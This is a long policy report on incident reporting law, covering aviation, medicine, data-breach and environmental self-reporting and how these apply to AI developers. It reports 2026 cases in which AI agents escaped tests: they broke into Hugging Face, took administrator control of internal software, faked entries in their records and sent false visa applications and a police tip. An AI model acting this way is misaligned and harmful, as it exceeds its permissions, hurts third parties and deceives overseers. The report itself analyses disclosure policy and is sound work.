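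In the first year staff filed 5,740 reports, nearly twice as many as the Board had expected. Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues (2005) called this a positive sign in *The Danish patient safety experience*. They worked for the Danish Society for Patient Safety, which had campaigned for the law, but they acknowledged its main weakness: hospitals were acting on reports locally, while the national authority had produced few suggestions for change.

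Copenhagen's hospitals, for example, received 12 reports of surgery planned or performed on the wrong patient or body part. Staff noticed the mistake before the first incision in five cases. The hospitals then introduced a checking procedure in all surgical departments. Nobody had published figures showing how many injuries this prevented, though it plausibly prevented some.

Danish hospital staff filed 42,797 reports in 2016. CPH Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017) noted that the number of reports had been falling since 2013 and that the true number of incidents was probably much higher. One study of an emergency department estimated that staff reported only 4% of incidents. At that rate, 40 reports would represent 1,000 incidents, and the number of reports could double without any increase in incidents.

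Fear of punishment is not the only reason medical staff don't report incidents. In *Learning and feedback from the Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved*, Moeller and colleagues (2016) cite a 2006 evaluation in which 16% of doctors and 20% of nurses said they did not report incidents because they did not believe the system could prevent new ones. Moeller and colleagues also surveyed the staff responsible for patient safety in one region, and only about a third said they often or always checked whether the changes they made after a report had worked. Staff who never hear what came of their reports have little reason to file more, even if the law protects them.

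The most direct evidence about safety is discouraging. For *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective* (2010), Jensen, Christensen and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed key people. They found no evidence that the law had made patients safer, despite the substantial resources spent on reporting. Such a review could miss a modest improvement, so it doesn't prove the law failed. But even the Danish Society for Patient Safety called for more lessons and less bureaucracy in *Optimisation of the Danish incident reporting system* (2016).

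The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is meant to help hospitals learn from mistakes while still letting victims seek compensation. A hospital can voluntarily send its account of what went wrong to a patient safety organisation, which collects such accounts from many hospitals and advises them. With narrow exceptions, a patient who sues can't obtain the account or use it in court. The patient can still obtain the hospital's ordinary medical records, and the hospital remains liable for the injury.

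This protection probably matters to doctors. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of litigation, although such statements are weak evidence of what they would actually do. The evidence on results is also self-reported. The health department's inspector general found in *Patient Safety Organizations: Hospital Participation, Value, and Challenges* (2019) that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and that most of those believed its feedback had helped to prevent harm. Hospitals that pay for a service and keep using it are likely to think well of it, so their opinions can't replace a count of injuries.

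### When the company has to confess

Pilots and nurses report as individuals, and most of the protection in aviation and medicine is for them. An AI developer is a company, which can weigh its options with lawyers before it discloses anything. Laws on data breaches, pollution and defective products are more relevant to that decision.

In the early 2000s, US states began requiring companies to notify people whose personal data had been lost or stolen. These laws give the companies little protection. They are meant to let people guard their accounts, and to make companies more careful by exposing them to embarrassment and cost. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used the states' different adoption dates to estimate the laws' effect on identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009.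 They concluded that the laws had reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They attributed up to 35% of known identity thefts to companies' breaches, so the laws cut overall identity theft by about 2% at most.

Later work found larger effects when companies also had to tell an authority. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to stay silent even when the thief had also stolen the key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

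Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, because people who receive a notice may become more likely to detect a theft and complain. That would make the laws look less effective than they are. This is still some of the best evidence in any of these fields that disclosure reduces harm, and it comes from compulsory disclosure with hardly any protection. The people who received notices could protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and organisations that AI agents break into can also take steps to protect themselves.

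Judging by share prices alone, companies seem to benefit from disclosing cyberattacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month when investors learned of the attack, share values fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and by about 3.6% if it had not.

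In Amir, Levi and Livne's sample, the loss in company value was nearly 3 percentage points larger when managers withheld an attack than when they disclosed it. But their evidence suggests that managers withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price more anyway, so we can't tell how much of the difference is a penalty for hiding the attack. The sample also contains no attacks that stayed secret, which are the relevant comparison for a manager who expects never to be caught. They estimate that managers disclose when investors already see about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. This fits the simple model of disclosure, in which companies mainly disclose what others are likely to find out.

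Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced fines to companies that report their own violations. If a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the EPA can waive all of the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company found the violation by chance, it gets 75% off that part. The EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules, so that careful competitors don't lose out. The reductions don't apply to repeated violations, those that caused serious harm, or those the authorities would have found anyway.

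In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to use the offer to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. The discount worked best when facilities otherwise faced a credible threat of punishment.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities which reported violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections away from these facilities, and the improvement suggests that they were right to. Companies that already planned to clean up may have been the ones that chose to report, so the discount may not have caused all of the improvement. But no other study here tracks what those who reported did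 afterward.

Aviation has a similar arrangement for companies. When an airline discloses an apparent violation, the FAA sends it a letter of correction instead of a fine. This is a closer precedent for AI developers than the better-known system for pilots.

Chris Parker compared AI incidents with product recalls, which show how companies behave when they can dispute what counts as a defect. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which documents they had to give the US road safety regulator. They denied defects, answered questions in confusing language and insisted that the problems were unrelated to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

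Parker's analogy has its limits. Buie-Moltz points out that a manufacturer can usually identify and replace a faulty car part, whereas an AI system may behave differently when its instructions or surroundings change. A recalled product is also already in use by thousands of customers, whose complaints give the regulator an independent source of information, while an agent in a test environment has no customers.

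### What carries over to AI developers

Wei and Heim found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because each goal calls for a different design. Regulators usually run compulsory systems, which take reports of serious harm from companies and can lead to penalties. Bodies without the power to punish usually run voluntary systems, which collect near misses and lesser problems. Aviation has both kinds, and a pilot's report to NASA does not replace the report an airline must make after an accident.

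Under rules like aviation's, OpenAI would probably have received no protection for the break-in at Hugging Face, which is closer to an accident than to a near miss. The earlier warning signs are better candidates for protection. OpenAI might have earned a waiver by reporting the forbidden internet access that its staff saw around 26 May, but only if it did so by early June. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July would be harder to excuse as inadvertent because it was deliberate, even though nobody there wanted the agents to attack another company. People who cite aviation as a reason to protect AI developers should accept these limits too.

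Anonymity would protect a developer much less than it protects a pilot. NASA can hide one pilot among the many thousands who fly similar routes. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so rivals could often identify the company from an account of what an agent did, on which kind of task and at what scale. Wei and Heim found that compulsory reporting systems for companies mostly don't offer anonymity. The recipient knows who reported and may or may not tell others. AI developers would therefore have to rely mainly on a ban on using reports against them for the protection that pilots get from anonymity.

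Having few developers also makes it easier to study each report closely. NASA needs a large database to spot trends among 100,000 short reports, but an AI office would receive far fewer and could spend weeks on each one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, may be a better model for this kind of work than ASRS. It has no regulatory powers, and companies take part in its investigations partly because that gives them access to its findings.

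Competition may keep developers from joining a voluntary reporting system. Airlines compete too, and before the TWA crash the airline whose crew had narrowly missed the mountain told only its own pilots. But Wei and Heim think the present rivalry among AI developers may inhibit voluntary reporting more than competition does in aviation. Some of aviation's other reporting programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 shows that rivalry doesn't always prevent disclosure, but it came during intense public attention, and a voluntary system also has to work at ordinary times.

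The hardest difference to overcome is that outsiders often can't see an AI incident, whereas a controller can notice an aircraft at the wrong altitude, a patient can complain and an inspector can visit a factory. Short and Toffel's results suggest that few companies report their own violations in return for a smaller penalty when they don't expect anyone to check, so smaller penalties alone would probably not get many AI incidents disclosed.

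Invisible incidents also make a rise in AI reports harder to interpret than a rise in other fields, which have independent estimates of how many incidents occur. Danish researchers read patients' records before the reporting system existed, and a study of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft estimated that 91% of them reached the FAA's reporting systems. A similar estimate for AI would require somebody outside the company to read a random sample of its logs.

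Useful reports may also contain commercial secrets. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, although other developers may need these details to learn from an incident. Aviation organisations had a milder version of this worry in 1976, and before they would recommend ASRS to their members, they had NASA omit the names of airlines and the make and model of each aircraft from its database. Pilots could still learn from an account of a misunderstood clearance without those details, but an account of an escaped agent is much less useful to other developers if it leaves out how the agent was trained.

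## What the law requires and penalises after an AI incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no US law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone. A European law may have, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a company's internal tests. Most rules about AI incidents apply only after deaths, injuries or very large losses. Whether the rules for ordinary break-ins apply mostly depends on what data the intruder reached or who owns the company.

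The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom to tell, and how fast | The breach at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's emergency office within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Not covered, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same events | The state, within 72 hours | Probably not covered |
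| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | The public, four business days after the company decides that it matters | Not covered, because OpenAI was privately owned |
| State data breach laws | Exposure of certain personal data | The people affected, and sometimes regulators; deadlines vary | Covered only if it exposed such data |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | A control incident or near miss | Those affected, federal agencies and the public; no deadline in days | Covered, but the guidance is voluntary |
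| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | Probably covered, with a five-day deadline |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a "high-risk" system | A national authority, within 2 to 15 days | Not covered |

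### California's threshold

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train frontier models, meaning those that take more than a set amount of computing power to train. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
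- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

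OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but a loss of control counts only if it injures somebody, and this one didn't. The fourth kind of incident is the closest fit, because some agents had faked entries in their records during a test meant to elicit hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. A regulator would still have to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It arguably did, because the law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the agents were trying to find out how a scorer worked, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

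California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Fischer and Presta find in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that none of the year's other escapes clearly met it either.

The penalty is also small. CNA puts it at up to $1 million per violation, for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In the earlier example, reporting an incident cost a developer $14 million, while silence cost it an average of $4.8 million. Adding a $1 million penalty for concealment would raise that average to only $5.1 million.

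New York nearly adopted a wider definition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face fits the first half of that test well. The state later brought the act into line with California's, which gave developers one definition to follow but excluded events like this one. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

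Illinois added a requirement that large developers hire outside auditors. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes the head of a startup coalition, who called the audits an expensive burden on companies with few or no lawyers, although the bill applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Audits may do more than the shorter deadline to encourage reporting, because leaving an incident unreported is riskier when an auditor can find it in the developer's records. But if an auditor found another breach like the one at Hugging Face, the developer could reply that it had no duty to report it.

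### Laws written for ordinary break-ins

US securities rules require publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company itself makes that decision, but it can't delay unreasonably. OpenAI was private in July. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so the rule will apply to it once its shares trade.

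Even then, the rule fits agent incidents badly because it defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or information. A listed company in OpenAI's position would have had to consider whether the agents' takeover of Artifactory, the package software inside OpenAI's network, was material. But if agents damage only somebody else's servers, their developer may not have a "cybersecurity incident" under this definition.

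Data breach laws, which all 50 states have, leave a similar gap. The duty to notify people generally falls on the company that owns or licenses the data. If an agent copies a clinic's patient list, the clinic has to notify the patients, but the developer has the logs that show what the agent took. Fischer and Presta add that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, in which case these laws require nothing from either party.

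Criminal law is also a poor fit. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prosecutors must prove that somebody intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. When an AI agent acts without instructions, there may be no such person. CNA reports that the Justice Department could instead use fraud, securities and other cybercrime laws and argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. That would be hard to prove for a developer's first incident but easier for its second, because prosecutors could use records of the first to show what the company knew.

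### What Washington asks for

The federal guidance of October 2026 clearly covers the Hugging Face breach, since agents compromised their operator's controls without being instructed to. Under the guidance, developers should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including companies that the agents only passed through to reach a final target. Developers should also give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts, according to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a law firm's summary in National Law Review.

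After meeting their legal duties, developers should send voluntary reports to centres at NIST and the NSA. The reports should focus on what the agents did without permission and why, since other developers would learn little from a list of compromised systems. Finally, developers should tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", a phrase quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (2026).

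Nobody can fine a developer for ignoring this advice, but National Law Review expects it to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give it force in lawsuits and contracts. The same article advises companies to run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep the results out of court. A developer could follow both recommendations by handing over its transcripts and withholding its analysis of the causes. Victims could then repair their systems, but other developers would learn less.

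The White House had already made a harsher demand. On 4 October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within a week Anthropic's latest disclosures had become public. Its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department website and sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The task force responded that every developer must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm, and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

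The statement did not name a penalty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. It could hardly have named one, because a task force can't create a duty that Congress has not enacted. Clayton seems to have recognised this gap. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, so they are due in February 2027.

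Developers have meanwhile found it hard to tell what the government wants. Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, said on 4 November that it would list all the laws that apply to developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* (2026). In a clear change from October's threats, the task force asked agencies the same month to ease liability for a year so that companies would report more, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg.

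Companies also agreed to internal controls and outside audits in an accord they signed at the White House in September. After a meeting in early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reported that the companies are to appoint internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and judge whether they have kept to the accord. The accord is not legally binding, but a developer that publicly claims to follow it and doesn't could face legal action for deception.

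### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, would require developers of the most capable AI systems to report safety incidents, publish information about those systems, plan for severe risks and submit to outside review. Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, as part of a package they had released in draft in June. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

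In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads the effort, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report escapes. If it passes, its definition of a safety incident will determine whether it improves on state law. If Congress copied California's definition, three state laws that don't cover the Hugging Face breach would be replaced by a national law that doesn't cover it either.

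A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover the OpenAI incident. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a duty to tell the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering dangerous activity, even if it causes no injury. Such activity includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight. For OpenAI, the seven days could have started with the alarm of 27 June, when security staff saw agents using Artifactory as a way into the rest of the network, and ended on 4 July, a week before the break-in. Companies could send a first report and complete it later, which suits incidents that engineers take weeks to understand.

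### Europe's wider duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
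- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this list. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. Stolen credentials and a week of emergency work are a real loss, but they don't clearly amount to serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding.

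The code of practice fills the gap for companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. The Commission published it in 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the act. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A signatory must send a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

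OpenAI seems to have met the five-day deadline if the period began on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). However, OpenAI's staff had found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due on 10 July, the day before agents entered Hugging Face. Someone at OpenAI would then have had to document the Artifactory takeover before the attack on Hugging Face began, though a report to Brussels alone would not have stopped the agents.

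It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies at all, and a court may have to decide. The Act generally exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. According to an unnamed Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026), the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. This is sensible policy, because an escaped agent does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. It is harder to defend as a reading of the text, because a developer couldn't know whether the law covered its test until something went wrong.

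Article 73 is less relevant here because it covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and a research agent taking a hacking test is not one. It requires companies that sell these systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days in most cases, ten if someone dies, and two if the harm is widespread or infrastructure is disrupted. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

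European fines are much larger than American ones. Under the act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum often given in news reports, €35 million or 7% of turnover, is for prohibited uses of AI. At 3%, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The threat is strong where the duty clearly applies, but weaker for a developer that believes its incident falls outside the definition.

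### What the investigators want to know

A government may investigate a developer that has disclosed an incident because of the incident itself, a delay in reporting it, the quality of the report or the developer's general safety practices. Other companies are likely to draw different lessons in each case, if they can tell which concern led to the investigation.

The EU's inquiry covers both the quality of the companies' reporting and the conduct behind the incidents. The AI Office judged the information that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and asked both for more, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* (2026), citing Euronews. It also asked about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models. When the news came out in October, the Commission had only requested information, though many accounts call this an investigation.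 The Commission had found no breach of the law and imposed no sanction.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after both companies had come forward. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the first formal requests to 29 August and lists their subjects as security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The requests that officials confirmed in October covered the same subjects, so they may be the August requests or a later round.

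The Commission can fine a developer whose answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers don't satisfy it. The fine is reasonable, because a regulator can't work from false answers, but it could discourage early accounts like OpenAI's first one in July, which the company later had to correct.

In a second European case, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's turned a German wiki for programmers into a message board between May and July. Four outside researchers exposed this in September. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but that its spokesman would not say when. The date matters because a report sent before the researchers published would be evidence that the reporting duty works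 without outside pressure, while a later one would suggest the opposite. The spokesman stressed that the act requires reports to be accurate. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating this incident as well.

OpenAI has been criticised in Australia for its delay in reporting that one of its agents had breached a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed an inbox for general public enquiries. TechRadar puts the delay at 84 days, counting from the breach itself. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. The email shows why a duty to notify should specify a recipient. Without one, a developer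 could meet a deadline with a message that nobody responsible reads for days.

The rebuke to Anthropic in October is the hardest of these reactions to classify. Anthropic had found the visa applications and the false police tip in its own records and reported them. Clayton said publicly that his task force had immediately instructed the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat, and he used the visa applications to argue for mandatory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk. He was addressing the conduct and the repair, and nobody in the administration objected to Anthropic's disclosure. Still, other developers could see that the company the White House criticised by name was the one that had come forward.

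The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. Under a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery, Anthropic may have been on time or a few days late. Nearly all of the delay came before discovery, a period that no reporting deadline in US or EU law covers.

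US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported in September. The inquiry seems to be mainly about the breach itself. Congress can't fine a company, but it can publish documents and call witnesses, so an inquiry can add a good deal to the damage an incident does to a company's reputation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. If so, the FTC did not open it because of this incident or to punish OpenAI for disclosing it. Shorouk News describes the subject of the investigation as product safety.

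The disclosures can still become evidence. CNA explains that the FTC can act against companies that mislead people about safety, for instance by concealing known weaknesses or making false claims about safeguards. If a developer advertised its test environments as secure and then reported how agents got out of one, any penalty would be for the advertisement, but the report would help prove it false.

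In November the Justice Department announced a task force that will coordinate its AI cases and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and assessing companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Until that guidance appears, developers don't know how much credit prosecutors will give them for disclosing an incident.

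None of these bodies is known to have penalised a company for disclosing an incident. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, named Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic when she listed recent losses of control, but the requests she confirmed went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had told the Commission about their incidents by July. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public about break-ins by its Gemini model nearly two months after learning of them, and only when a newspaper asked for comment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents also came to light earlier, which may fully explain why the confirmed requests went to them. But a manager deciding whether to report the next incident may conclude that they received the requests because they reported.

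### Punished for hiding: Uber and Cruise

Two older US cases show what happens when a company or its managers conceal an incident from the authorities.

In November 2016, two hackers told the ride-hailing company Uber that they had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over a smaller breach from 2014, and Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, had testified to the agency ten days earlier. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. The hackers had to sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber told neither the FTC nor the people affected until a new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later.

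In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and actively concealing the hackers' felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access.

Uber itself paid $148 million to the states over the late notification, but it avoided federal prosecution. Prosecutors gave weight to the new managers' decision to investigate and disclose the breach. The company that eventually disclosed the breach thus received more lenient treatment than the executive who had hidden it, although the company had far more money.

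Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported its accident quickly but left out that its car had dragged the victim. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met regulators that day and played a video of the crash, but didn't mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had wanted the video to "speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some of the meetings.

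Federal rules required a written report within a day and an update within ten. Both of Cruise's reports left out the dragging. Cruise's fines totalled about $2.1 million: $1.5 million from the federal road safety regulator, $112,500 from California's utilities regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine after it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. California's motor vehicle department did far more damage to the company when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly for misrepresenting the vehicle's safety. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

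Cruise had not caused the first collision, and it might have faced much lighter penalties if it had reported candidly. But the department also suspended its permits because it considered the vehicles unsafe, so Cruise might have lost the permits anyway.

The authorities punished Sullivan and Cruise for deception, not for silence alone. Sullivan deceived the FTC while it was investigating Uber's security, and Cruise filed false reports when the law required accurate ones. Without the FTC's investigation, Sullivan would have had no proceeding to obstruct, but the breach laws would still have required Uber to notify the drivers.

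OpenAI and Anthropic are now in a position more like Uber's in 2016. Federal and European officials are asking both companies about safety, so an executive who hid a related incident from those officials could face prosecution or expose the company to a large fine. A false statement to a US agency can be a crime even in a voluntary report. But a developer that has told nobody anything, and that no agency has questioned, can still keep quiet about an escape without clearly breaking any US law if the escape hurt nobody and exposed no personal data.

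## How protected reporting could be built, and the case against it

Lawmakers could require developers to report escapes, protect those that do, or do both. A developer may fear a fine, the use of its own words in court, the release of its report to journalists and rivals, or the official who reads it first. Each fear needs a different protection. Laws on cyberattacks, personal data and transport accidents already contain most of these protections, so an AI law could adapt them.

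### Lower fines and use bans

Reducing or waiving fines eases the fear of the regulator's penalty but somewhat weakens deterrence. The protection is also limited, because an agency can usually waive only its own fines. If the FTC promised leniency, a state attorney general or the victim could still sue over the same incident. Senator Hawley has suggested that Congress make developers criminally liable when their agents hack into computers (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). If Congress agreed, waiving civil fines would not remove the threat of criminal liability, which executives probably fear most.

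A use ban lets companies report an incident without fear that the report will be used to punish them. Under EU law, a company that loses personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act adds that the authorities may use this notification to fine or prosecute the company only if the company consents. This follows a principle from criminal law that the state should not convict people using reports it forced them to make. The German rule does not affect victims' claims for damages.

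A use ban forces investigators to prove the reported facts again from other evidence. This is harder after an AI incident than after most break-ins, because the developer holds nearly all of the evidence. The developer could also argue that investigators found every later document by following leads in its report. The law should therefore state that an authority may demand the original logs in the ordinary way, even if it first learned of them from a report.

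The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has a more detailed ban. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious attacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. With some exceptions, regulators may not penalise a company using information they have only from its report. Nobody may use the report, or any drafts the company wrote solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. Emails, logs and other records that the company would have kept anyway remain available to plaintiffs.

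CIRCIA also gives companies a reason to report on time. If a company does not report and CISA has to subpoena the facts, the agency can pass the answers to regulators and prosecutors, so the company may lose protection it would have had by reporting. An AI law could copy this rule almost word for word.

Four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, its reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final rule and sent it to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and require reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransom payments. It would mostly cover attacks on the reporting company's own systems, so after a breach like the one in July, Hugging Face might have to report but OpenAI might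 not. P’ng (2025), in *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace*, argues that CIRCIA falls short of what the government needs and calls for a comprehensive mandate.

Europe's NIS2 directive, in force since 2023, governs cybersecurity in important industries and offers much less protection. Article 23 requires a company to send a warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Notifying alone does not increase the company's liability, but a regulator can still fine it for poor security that the notification reveals.

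### Keeping the report out of other hands

Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, so without an exemption, a journalist, a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain a developer's confidential report. CIRCIA exempts its reports from federal and state public-records laws. But such an exemption also keeps outsiders from checking the agency, so if ten developers reported the same fault and the agency did nothing, nobody outside would know.

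The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a similar exemption for companies that share signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address, with each other or the government. It also protects them from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims against competitors that exchange information. A developer could probably use it to share the addresses and malicious code its agent had used, but probably not an account of how training had gone wrong.

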